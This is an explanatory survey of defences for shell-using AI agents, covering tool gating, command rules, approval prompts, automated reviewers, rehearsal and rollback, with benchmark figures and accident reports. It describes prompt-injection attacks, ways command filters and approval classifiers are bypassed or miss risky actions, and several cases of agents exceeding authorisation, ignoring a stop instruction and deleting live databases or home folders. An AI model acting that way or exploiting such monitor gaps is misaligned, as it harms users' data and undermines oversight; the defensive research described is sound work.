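Reading carries a risk of 0, a reversible change 1, and an action that is irreversible or visible to outsiders 4. λ defaults to 2, so one irreversible action adds 9 to the score (1 for the step and 8 for the risk), as much as nine steps that only read. A low λ is safe but inconvenient. At 0.5, the software sometimes chose a short, dangerous route and then withheld the tool that route required, and half the tasks that needed authorisation failed.

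Iyer and Babu tested the system on 182 tasks with 100 simulated tools for email, calendars and files. For the attacks, they used a scripted agent that obeyed any injected instruction if the necessary tool was visible. The agent completed every ordinary task under all five methods in the table.

| Tools the agent could see | Risky tools visible per step | Injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All tools | 26.00 | 100% |
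| The ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 100% |
| Tools that could run at that point | 1.51 | 75% |
| Tools needed for the next step | 0.20 | 25% |
| Tools needed and authorised (causal gating, λ = 2) | 0.18 | 0% |

The last two methods had the same attack success rates, 25% and 0%, across seven commercial and open models. But Iyer and Babu wrote both the defence and the tasks, and the 25% reflects the 20 of 80 attack tasks in which they had placed a dangerous shortcut. When injected text could forge an authorisation, the attack success rate with causal gating also rose to 25%. Some of the authorisations are also generous. The benchmark treats reading an email as approval to delete it, while a real system would presumably ask the user.

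These tests, like those of Zhang and colleagues, used separate tools with fixed purposes, not real shell commands. A shell can send messages, delete files and contact other services, so hiding `send_email` achieves little if the agent has a shell and the right credentials. A coding agent needs its shell for most of its work, but the harness could withhold it during steps that involve only reading, such as summarising a stranger's bug report.

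### Replacing general commands with narrow ones

Some agents need only a few of the things a shell can do. A developer can replace `find`, for example, with a file-search tool that accepts a folder and a name pattern and returns a list of matching files. Unlike `find`, the tool has no option to delete files or start programs. The harness should pass the folder and pattern to the search code as plain data, not paste them into a shell command.

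Narrow tools work well for remote systems too. Many companies run their services on Kubernetes, which manages containers across a group of machines. Its command-line program, `kubectl`, can inspect, change or delete almost anything the user's account permits. A developer who wants help with debugging could instead give the agent a tool that returns the latest log entries for a named service. The tool holds the credential, so the agent never receives it.

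The developer has to anticipate each useful operation, as with the action selector pattern, although here the model can read the results and choose what to do next. A tool's name can also make it seem more limited than it is. Tests are programs, and a coding agent can edit them before it runs them, so a tool called "Run the project's tests" is nearly as powerful as a shell and needs the same sandbox. A safe substitute for `find` also doesn't help much if the agent can still run the original in a shell.

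### OpenAI's command rules

Command rules let a developer give an agent a shell but treat some commands differently from others. A Codex rule pairs the first words of a command with a decision. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, Codex runs an "allow" command outside the sandbox without asking, asks each time before running a "prompt" command, and refuses to run a "forbidden" one. If several rules match, Codex applies the strictest. Developers should therefore review each "allow" rule as an exception to the sandbox.

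The configuration examples that OpenAI published in May 2026 contain two rules. The first allows `gh pr view` and `gh pr list`, which display pull requests (proposed changes to a GitHub project), but does not cover the commands for merging or closing them. The second allows `kubectl get`, which lists the resources in a cluster, `kubectl describe`, which shows their details, and `kubectl logs`, which prints a program's output.

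Engineers constantly use commands meant only to read information, such as `gh pr view` and `kubectl get`, so frequent approval requests would be tiresome. But reading can still cause harm. Anyone can open a pull request on a public project, so `gh pr view` may put a stranger's instructions into the prompt. Logs can contain personal data, and `kubectl get` can display passwords stored in the cluster if the user's account is allowed to read them. Because these commands run outside the sandbox, the credential is the main remaining limit on them. A developer who copies the `kubectl` rule should pair it with an account that cannot read stored passwords.

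The examples also include a requirements file, whose settings users cannot override. It allows only two sandbox modes, one that can only read files and one that can also write in the workspace, so users cannot turn the sandbox off. The file limits web searches to OpenAI's stored copies of pages. It also sets a network policy that blocks `pastebin.com`, a site for sharing text, and automatically permits OpenAI's own sites and a Microsoft login page. The policy also lets Codex contact services on the user's own computer. This is convenient for testing software, but Codex blocks it by default.

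Some of these limits are less strict than they appear. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes a setting that makes the administrator's list of permitted sites exclusive, but the published file does not include it, so users can apparently add their own sites. Several other settings are in an ordinary configuration file instead of the requirements file. They cover the automatic reviewer, the login method and a folder named `~/development`, where Codex may write without asking. If a programmer keeps every project in that folder, an agent working on one project can change all the others.

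Administrators can lock more settings than the published examples do. They can restrict when Codex asks for approval, who reviews the requests, which tool servers may run and which files Codex may read. But on Windows, the ban on reading files covers only Codex's file tools and not shell commands, which is a serious gap for a shell agent.

In Codex, an administrator's command rules can only require approval for a command or forbid it. The strictest rule applies, so a user who allows all `kubectl` commands cannot undo an administrator's ban on `kubectl delete`. But Codex fetches the company's online requirements on a "best-effort" basis, and if it cannot reach the server and has no valid stored copy, it runs without them. An organisation that wants restrictions to apply even then should also install a requirements file on each machine.

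Users can add "allow" rules when they approve a command, and Codex may suggest the wording, which can easily be too broad. A rule for `gh pr view` permits viewing pull requests, while a rule for `gh` alone would permit everything the program can do, including deleting a project if the login allows it.

To catch such mistakes, developers can list commands that a rule should and should not match, and Codex checks these examples when it loads the rule. One of OpenAI's examples shows that a command's words must appear in exactly the order given in the rule. Failing to match is more dangerous for a "forbidden" rule than for an "allow" rule, which is Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for fail-safe defaults.

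Codex also splits simple lines that contain several commands and checks each command separately. OpenAI's example is `git add . && rm -rf /`, which records changes in a project and then tries to delete every file on the machine. A rule that allows `git add` does not allow the deletion. If a line contains more complicated features, such as variables or loops, Codex applies the rules to the line as a whole. A rule for `git add` would then not match, even if everything in the line were harmless.

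### Fitting the limits to each task

Fixed rules cannot adapt to an agent whose needs change with every request. Christodorescu and colleagues consider clearing the agent's memory and choosing new permissions for each request. This is secure, but the agent loses what it has learned. They recommend policy languages (formal notations for permissions) that would let software work out how a new policy changes the agent's overall authority.

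AgentSandbox, by Zhang and colleagues, creates a temporary agent for each task to deal with outside services, then removes it when the task ends. A permanent agent holds the user's profile but has no direct contact with those services. Another component selects the data the task requires and passes it to the temporary agent, and a separate filter checks all traffic in both directions. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 4.34% of the time on average, about half the rate with the simple tool filter. The agent completed 82% of ordinary tasks, almost as many as without protection. The design would suit short-lived credentials, which could expire with the temporary agent, but they tested it only on AgentDojo's discrete tools.

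*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) provides a policy language of the kind Christodorescu and colleagues want. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments and either allows or forbids the call. The software blocks any call that no rule allows. A model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted on Slack, so the model proposes adding tools to read mail and post to Slack. This requires approval because it expands the policy. Once the agent learns the correct Slack recipient, the model proposes allowing posts only to that person. This narrows the policy, so it takes effect automatically. If another email tells the agent to forward the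 inbox to a stranger, the agent would need permission to send email, which is another expansion that the approver can refuse.

An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can hold, tells the two kinds of change apart. If A(P) is the set of calls that the old policy P allows, and A(P′) the set that the new policy allows, a change takes effect without approval only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

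so every call the new policy allows was already allowed. The model that writes the policies may be fooled, but it cannot add a permission without approval.

With GPT-4o, Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another benchmark of discrete tools, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent lost little usefulness on either. Only 6% of policy changes on AgentDojo were expansions. In these tests, Shi and colleagues had the software approve every expansion to imitate a careless user, so the solver blocked nothing and the results mostly show that the model wrote good policies. The first policy alone reduced the success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attacks succeeded.

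*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes two criticisms of Progent: people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and automatic updates depend on a model to filter out malicious instructions. The solver largely resolves the second problem, provided someone reviews the expansions. The first still applies to any organisation that writes its own rules.

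Users can add Progent to a finished agent through a proxy, but the proxy does not cover tools built into the agent, and many coding agents have a built-in shell. For those agents, a developer would have to add Progent to the agent's own code. Progent would also treat the whole shell command as one piece of text. Its solver could prove that a new policy allows no command text that the old one blocked, but not what the permitted commands would do.

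In *ClawGuard* (2026), a model turns the user's request into lists of permitted and forbidden websites, files and command prefixes before the agent reads any outside material. When the model cannot tell whether the task requires something, it is instructed to favour asking the user. The rules are specific to the task, but they still work by matching text.

### Judging a command by its text

The main objection to command rules is that different commands can have the same effect. A sample rule in OpenAI's documentation unintentionally illustrates this. It forbids `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, and suggests `git clean -fd` instead. That command is narrower than `rm`, but it still deletes files that Git has never recorded and so cannot restore. Kim and colleagues argue more generally that nobody can reliably predict a command's effects from its text, because they also depend on the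 circumstances in which it runs.

Command filters have often failed in practice. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) counts 171 public security advisories about bypassed approval of shell commands between July 2025 and October 2026.

Li's proposed defence, ShellPlan, addresses part of the problem. A typical coding agent checks the text of a command and then passes the same text to a shell, which interprets it again. ShellPlan interprets the command once, turns it into a list of programs and arguments, checks that list and runs exactly what it checked, without a shell. It accepts only part of the shell's language. It also describes which arguments count as safe for each program and refers anything else to the user.

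Li tested ShellPlan on real shell commands, and it allowed none of 4,174 harmful cases. In a separate test with ten models, attacks succeeded in none of 90 runs with ShellPlan, compared with 62 of 90 without protection. The models completed 74 of 100 harmless tasks with ShellPlan, compared with 93 without protection. Most of the loss came from weaker models. The six frontier models completed 56 of 60 tasks, and the other four completed only 18 of 40, so a developer who uses a small model would see many more harmless tasks fail.

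ShellPlan shows that a command check can be strict and still useful, but it covers only some kinds of harm. Li's threat model excludes disclosure of files outside the project, and the guarantees about effects apply only to programs that ShellPlan has descriptions for. A test suite or build script can run arbitrary code, so the operating system still has to restrict it while it runs.

The best reply to the objection is that command rules can supplement a sandbox instead of serving as the boundary themselves. OpenAI recommends them for specific exceptions to the sandbox, which saves users from repeatedly approving commands such as `gh pr view`. They also catch accidental errors, since a model that has misread a folder name will probably propose a plain `rm` rather than a disguised one. A refusal can include a safer suggestion so that the agent can continue working.

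A developer can test whether a design relies too heavily on rules by assuming that every "forbidden" rule fails. If the agent could then delete the company's database, it should not hold a credential that allows the deletion.

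## Approving, rehearsing and undoing risky commands

Some agents need permissions that also let them do damage. An agent that tidies a software project has to be able to delete branches, the separate lines of work where programmers develop changes. The credential that lets it delete an abandoned branch also lets it delete a colleague's unfinished work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case in which a user asked for help to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

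Permissions describe what an agent may do in general. The best argument for an approval step is that only someone who knows the purpose of a task can judge whether the user wants a permitted command to run at that moment.

The case for these safeguards is strongest when a mistake would be permanent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Where the reports showed whether the user could recover, 40% of cases involved some permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to fix. People are probably more likely to report bad outcomes, so permanent loss may be less common in practice. The figures also suggest that many losses could be prevented by pausing before the command runs or saving a copy of what it would destroy.

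### What triggers an approval request

The harness has to enforce the pause for approval, because a model may ignore an instruction to ask first. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

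The developer then has to choose which actions need the user's approval. Claude Code originally asked before every change, which produced many requests. By default, Codex asks only when a command needs to leave the sandbox. This interrupts the user far less often, but the user gets no warning before a command damages files inside the project.

A developer can also require approval based on whether an action is reversible. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose five classes, from R0 for actions that only read to R4 for irreversible effects such as disclosure. R1 covers changes that are exactly reversible, and R2 covers changes that are reversible except for a small difference the user accepts. Their software asks for approval before any action in R2 or above, and it treats unfamiliar tools as R4.

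A command's class can depend on its details. A database query that begins with `SELECT` usually only reads, but it can call a function that changes data, so `SELECT` alone does not justify an R0 rating. Assigning a class also takes judgement. When Sufi reviewed 148 tools with the help of an AI system, the ratings matched the project's own draft labels for only 75 of them.

Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs of harmless tasks and found that their software would have requested approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes. In 29 runs with successful attacks, their software would have paused the harmful action every time, while the simpler rule would have done so in 18. All of the improvement came from treating visits to web pages as a possible way to leak data. A developer who adopts these classes can therefore expect to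 catch more harmful actions with about the same number of approval requests.

### What the person sees

Most approval prompts show only the text of the next command. When that command is `python3 setup.py`, an example from Zhong and colleagues, the user cannot see the code in the file.

Sometimes even the full details of a request are not enough for the user to spot a problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are unremarkable, so the user can spot the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

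Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers. Each person used one screen and made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
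| The details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of the summary sentence is less certain, because after statistical adjustment the difference between the last two screens could be anything from 20 points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. The summary also did not help when the harm depended on a chain of several files. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen.

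The best screen took about twice as long to use as the simplest, so it suits a few important decisions better than a constant stream of small ones. The screen also needs a trustworthy source of facts. Hossain and colleagues use a recorder outside the agent to track which files were used to make which others, so the screen does not rely on what the agent reports.

The choices offered in an approval prompt also matter. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend showing users whether an action is reversible and letting them refuse either a single command or a whole approach. If users can refuse only the command, an agent that cannot delete a folder with `rm` may propose another way to delete it. Amazon's Bedrock Agents lets a reviewer change the details of an action before it runs, according to *The 2026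 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

### How long an approval lasts

Codex users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. The second option saves time, but the approval can be too broad, like a badly worded command rule. In one test by Zhong and colleagues, the user asked Codex to replace a word in a single file. Codex proposed a long command and offered not to ask again about `sed -i`. Accepting that offer would have let Codex edit any file with `sed -i` without asking. Zhong and colleagues instead attach the approval to the file's location, so it applies only to that file, whichever command the agent uses.

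Broad approvals are common. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow any Python or Node program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

Yan tested whether people would be safer if they set rules in advance. 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. The first group decided whether to approve each action, and the second decided only on actions that an automated reviewer passed on. The third began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. The third group blocked about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared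 with 60% for the first and 54% for the second.

The rules were rarely too permissive. Participants chose "ask" for 81% of them and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the first group. Yan did not establish why the rates differed, and some of the third group joined after random assignment had ended. Only a "never" rule guarantees a refusal, because an "ask" rule leaves the decision for later.

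The safest approval covers one exact command, and the harness requests approval again if any detail changes. In Codex, for example, a user who overrules the automated reviewer approves only a single retry of the refused action, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. Approvals of remote tools need particular care because the operator can change what a tool does after the user has accepted it.

### Before the user trusts a project

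Coding agents usually ask whether the user trusts a folder before starting work in it. This question is useful only if nothing in the folder has taken effect yet. In earlier versions of Claude Code, a stranger's project could include a hook that ran at start-up, before the question appeared, so a developer who refused to trust the folder was too late to stop the hook.

Anthropic advises developers of products like Claude Code to treat opening a project like a request from the internet. The project's files also should not be able to weaken the approval step. Claude Code ignores a project setting that would turn on its automated reviewer, and if a project setting would turn off permission checks, the session starts with manual approval (*Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, 2026).

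### What a 93% approval rate shows

Anthropic found that Claude Code users accepted about 93% of permission prompts, and later reported 97%. It believes many users approve prompts without reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

A high acceptance rate alone does not prove that reviewers have stopped paying attention. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive reviewer will approve 97%. To measure attention, a researcher needs to know how many harmful requests people approve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors and checking whether people catch them, or measuring whether people spend less time on each decision while their approval rate stays the same.

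Anthropic ran a test of the first kind with 1,053 paid testers. It replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command during a coding session. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the acceptance rate, although the testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less about the consequences.

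People did better in the other two experiments. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of harmful requests even with the simplest screen, and Yan's first group refused 60% of unrequested actions. The tasks differed, and so did the share of bad requests. It was half in one of these studies and 7 of 18 in the other, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. People probably look less carefully for problems they rarely encounter, and harmful commands are rare in real use.

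More approval requests could therefore make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that sends a person five hundred actions a day to review can have a worse outcome than one that sends five, because the reviewer tires. The argument rests on a mathematical model, not a study of people, but the decline among Anthropic's testers supports it.

Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching the work as a whole. This can be sensible when an agent is slowly rewriting a program, but it does not help with a command that deletes a folder in a fraction of a second.

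Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans are probably more debatable than single commands, so the gap does not directly measure how carefully users review each. But it suggests that developers could ask users to approve the goal and scope first, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes, and later ask only about the few commands that could cause lasting harm.

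### Automated reviewers

Claude Code's auto mode and OpenAI's auto-review replace most human approvals with a model's judgement. Claude Code now usually starts in auto mode.

In Claude Code's auto mode, Claude can read files and edit those inside the project without review. Most other actions, including shell commands that no narrow rule already allows, go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block them. A quick first check errs on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the same model reasons through the case more carefully and makes the final decision. When the classifier blocks a command, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

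The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations or the output of its tools. Claude's explanations therefore cannot influence the classifier's decisions, and instructions hidden in a web page do not reach it. But the classifier also lacks useful information. If Claude tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier cannot determine whether Claude found the job's number in a list or invented it.

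Anthropic measured two error rates when it introduced auto mode. The classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. It missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Employees had refused the 52 actions or Anthropic had flagged them afterwards, so the sample excludes any that nobody noticed.

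Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands, of which 10 are overeager. At these rates, the classifier would make the following errors:

overeager commands let through = 10 × 0.17 = 1.7

harmless commands blocked = 990 × 0.004 ≈ 4

It would block about 12 commands, 8 of them correctly. If only one command in 1,000 were overeager, it would still block about 4 harmless ones, so most of its refusals would be mistakes. Blocking a harmless command does little harm if Claude finds another way to continue, but letting an overeager one through could do much more.

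In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier is therefore weakest at judging what the user wanted, which was the original reason for asking a person to approve commands.

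Auto mode may still do better than a tired person reviewing commands. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test with 1,053 people. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic had not randomly assigned users to a mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

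*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of auto mode, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had, partly because auto mode does not review edits inside the project. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the paper, gives the rate as 81%. The test used 128 requests with a clear goal but a deliberately vague target, scope or level of risk. Such requests are harder than typical ones, but people do type things like "cancel my job" and "clean up old branches".

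OpenAI's auto-review checks only actions that would leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its use inside the company with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. Codex found another way to proceed after four of the seven refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

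OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had also approved, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 0.9% if the users were right. In a separate test, it caught 90.3% of overeager actions, compared with 83% for Anthropic's auto mode. These figures don't establish which product is safer, because OpenAI used artificial cases and Anthropic used real ones. Unlike Anthropic's reviewer, OpenAI's can read tool output, which gives it more context but exposes it to any instructions hidden there.

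Both companies warn against relying on these systems alone. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Rehearsing a command

A reviewer, whether a person or a model, can judge a command better after seeing what it will do. Some programs offer a dry run, which reports the planned changes without making them. For example, `git clean -n` lists the files that `git clean` would delete. A harness could require a dry run before any large deletion and include the list in the approval prompt. But many programs have no such option, and those that do may report the changes inaccurately. The files may also change between the dry run and the real command.

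A more general method is to run the real command in a disposable copy of the environment. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAPER, a system that does this for every shell command. CAPER saves the state of a container, runs the command there with the network disconnected and records the effects. A model then compares a short report of those effects with the user's request. If the model approves, CAPER keeps the results, so the command doesn't have to run again. If the model refuses, CAPER restores the saved state and gives the agent the reason.

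In one test, the user asked the agent to update a database with `make migrate`, a command that also deleted three tables. Claude Code's auto mode allowed it because the user had requested exactly that command. CAPER's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the reviewer blocked the change. The agent then made a backup and ran only the legitimate part of the update.

Wu and colleagues wrote 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command ran a tool with hidden harmful effects, and 102 harmless versions with the same commands. With Claude Code's auto mode, harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks. Replacing auto mode's classifier with CAPER reduced the rate to 6.9%. In the researchers' own harness, harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with CAPER, which blocked commands in 1% of the harmless versions. Without the report of effects, the same reviewer blocked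 commands in 61.8% of the harmless versions. Asking a model to predict the effects reduced harm but did not reduce these false alarms.

CAPER was less successful on a benchmark of 682 more varied tasks, but it still reduced harm from 19.7% without any approval to 6.7%. The share of tasks the agent completed safely also fell, from 57.4% to 48.6%. Rehearsal adds only about half a second to an approved command, on top of the reviewer's decision time of around three seconds. The main limitation of rehearsal is that a message to a real customer can't be tested without sending it. CAPER can record the attempt to connect, but a task that depends on the reply will fail.

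### Undoing a command

A checkpoint is a saved state that an agent or user can return to, and returning to it is called rollback. A backup is a separate copy, ideally kept where the agent cannot change it. Programmers often rely on Git for all three, but Git saves only the files it has been told to track, which often leaves out large data files and configuration files that contain passwords. Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent with enough access can delete.

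Zhong and colleagues' file system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a separate area outside the agent's control until the user accepts them. It also creates a checkpoint after each command, and the agent can see which files changed and return to an earlier checkpoint. They tested it with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly damaged files. Claude detected and reversed the damage in 8 of them. In the other 3 it treated the changes as intended, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS reduced requests to the user from 0.9 to 0.4 per task, with almost the same success rate.

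Wu and colleagues found that agents are less dependable at correcting themselves. On their 102 dangerous tasks, the agent used YoloFS to reverse changes in 66, and 35.3% of tasks ended in harm. This result appears to exclude the user's final review, an essential part of YoloFS, but a developer who skips that review can't count on the agent to notice its own mistakes.

Restoring an old state can also cause damage. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when someone else edits a file after the agent does. Restoring the copy the agent had started from erased the other person's work. Merging the versions preserved edits made to separate paragraphs, but a person had to resolve overlapping edits. Removing a database table that the agent had created also deleted a row someone had added since. A rollback tool should therefore check for later changes before it restores anything.

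### Effects that rollback cannot reach

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or user has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Many actions outside the agent's own machine fail at least one of these.

| Effect of the command | Can someone reverse it? | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
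| Changes or deletes a local file | Yes | A checkpoint or backup, and a check for later edits |
| Changes a shared database | Often, but other people's later changes may be lost | A recent backup and authority to restore it |
| Places an order | Partly, through cancellation or a refund | Knowledge of the supplier's terms and deadline |
| Sends a message or publishes a file | No, although a correction may help | Approval before it leaves |
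| Reveals an access key | No, but the owner can cancel the key | A quick way to replace it |

A compensating action, such as a cancellation or refund, offsets an effect without erasing it. *POLAR* (2026) works out a sequence of recovery steps before a tool runs, so the user can inspect them before deciding whether to run it. Another system, Planarian, saves the agent's local state and records a compensating action for each remote change. A supplier may refuse a refund, however, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this approach works only if the compensating action exists and succeeds.

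Restoring a checkpoint can even cause an agent to repeat an outside action. Suppose an agent emails a customer, crashes and restarts from a checkpoint made before the email. Its restored record doesn't include the email, so it sends another. The harness can prevent this by recording outside actions in a separate log, which rollback does not erase.

Few systems can undo outside effects, such as a sent message. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any form of rollback, and fewer still could reverse outside effects. For messages, a developer can instead delay sending. The agent places each message in an outbox, and the harness sends it once, after the user has had a chance to read it.

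## How much access a shell agent should have

Nobody can take back a sent message or a leaked key, so the safest way to prevent such harm is often to deny the agent the access it would need to cause it. But this also prevents useful work, and experts disagree about how far to go. Some would limit agents to low-risk tasks, while others accept wide access if the possible damage is limited. They also disagree about whether one agent should do many kinds of work, and whether better models make outside limits less necessary.

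### Low-risk tasks or capped damage

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They consider current evaluations too fragile and unrealistic to validate an agent's security reliably. They recommend starting with little access, expanding it in phases as evaluations justify it, and reducing it after failures.

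In the same month, May 2026, Anthropic described a much bolder practice. It now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected a year earlier, and it reports that its developers are more productive as a result. It argues that as agents learn to do the work of a person or a team, people lose more by not using them, so the task is to limit the damage agents can do. A sandbox or a narrow credential could set that limit. For example, an agent that can only read a database is suitable for far wider use than one that can change live data.

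The two positions overlap more than this suggests. Anthropic decided against releasing one model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 because it judged the potential damage too high, and its article recommends the agencies' guidance to readers. Anthropic and the agencies disagree about tasks that could cause serious but limited harm. For example, an agent might restart a company's live servers with a credential that cannot delete them. An outage would be costly, so the agencies would presumably leave the job to a person. Anthropic would presumably let the agent do it if the company could tolerate the worst outage the credential permits.

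Each side has reasons for its preference. Anthropic sells agents, and its engineers can build and test limits that many organisations could not. The agencies write for operators of critical infrastructure, where one failure could harm the public, but the agencies do not themselves lose the useful work that agents are forbidden to do.

### Accidents in which agents deleted data

Accidents give some evidence of what wide access can lead to. In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor deleted a company's database in nine seconds, as Mallett (2026) reported in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agent was doing a routine task for the startup PocketOS when it found an access key in the code. It used the key to delete the live database and its backups. Keeping the key out of files the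 agent could read, or using a key without permission to delete, would have prevented this. A separate credential for the backups would have made the loss recoverable.

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data. If the agent had only had a credential for the test database, the same mistake would have done no harm. An approval step would have been less reliable, because a user who also believed the command was for the test database would probably have approved it.

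The cause is clearest in a case that OpenAI investigated itself. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, on "a handful of reports" that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. This happened most often when users gave Codex full access without turning on the sandbox or the automated reviewer. The model tried to change `$HOME`, the variable that holds the location of the user's home folder, to point to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. Codex's default sandbox would normally have prevented this, because it allows writing only in the workspace and temporary folders.

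Two later accidents affected people outside the software industry. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season in October 2026. The backup also failed. The agent could have worked on a copy, with read-only access to the originals. In November, a law professor asked Claude to renumber some pages and lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. A shared folder that forbids deletion, which Claude Cowork offers, would have blocked an ordinary delete command. A checkpoint would have preserved both deleted and overwritten files.

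Other accounts come from individual users and appear to be unconfirmed. Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents, describes two bug reports from late 2025 in which Claude Code deleted a user's home folder. In one, the user had left permission prompts on, but the prompts did not show which files the command would affect. In the other, the agent had accidentally created a folder named `~`, which is also the shell's abbreviation for the home folder. When the agent tried to delete the new folder, the shell deleted the home folder instead. In the OpenAI forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user reported losing 700 GB after asking Codex to delete unnecessary files in a project. If these reports are accurate, a sandbox that limited writing to the project folder would have prevented all three losses. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* relays a similar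 allegation about Claude Code. If those files were inside the project, the developer would have needed a checkpoint or backup, because a coding agent's sandbox usually lets it delete project files.

At least three of these accidents began with a modest request: doing a routine coding task, cleaning up or renumbering pages. The users could reasonably have considered these requests low-risk, so a rule that allowed only low-risk tasks would probably not have helped, but limits on access would have. The accidents therefore support the agencies' advice about access more than their advice about tasks. They do not refute Anthropic's position, because nobody had effectively capped the damage.

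Accident reports also cannot show how often agents cause harm, because they leave out the tasks that agents completed safely. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, for example, counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker. Cyera has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells data security products.

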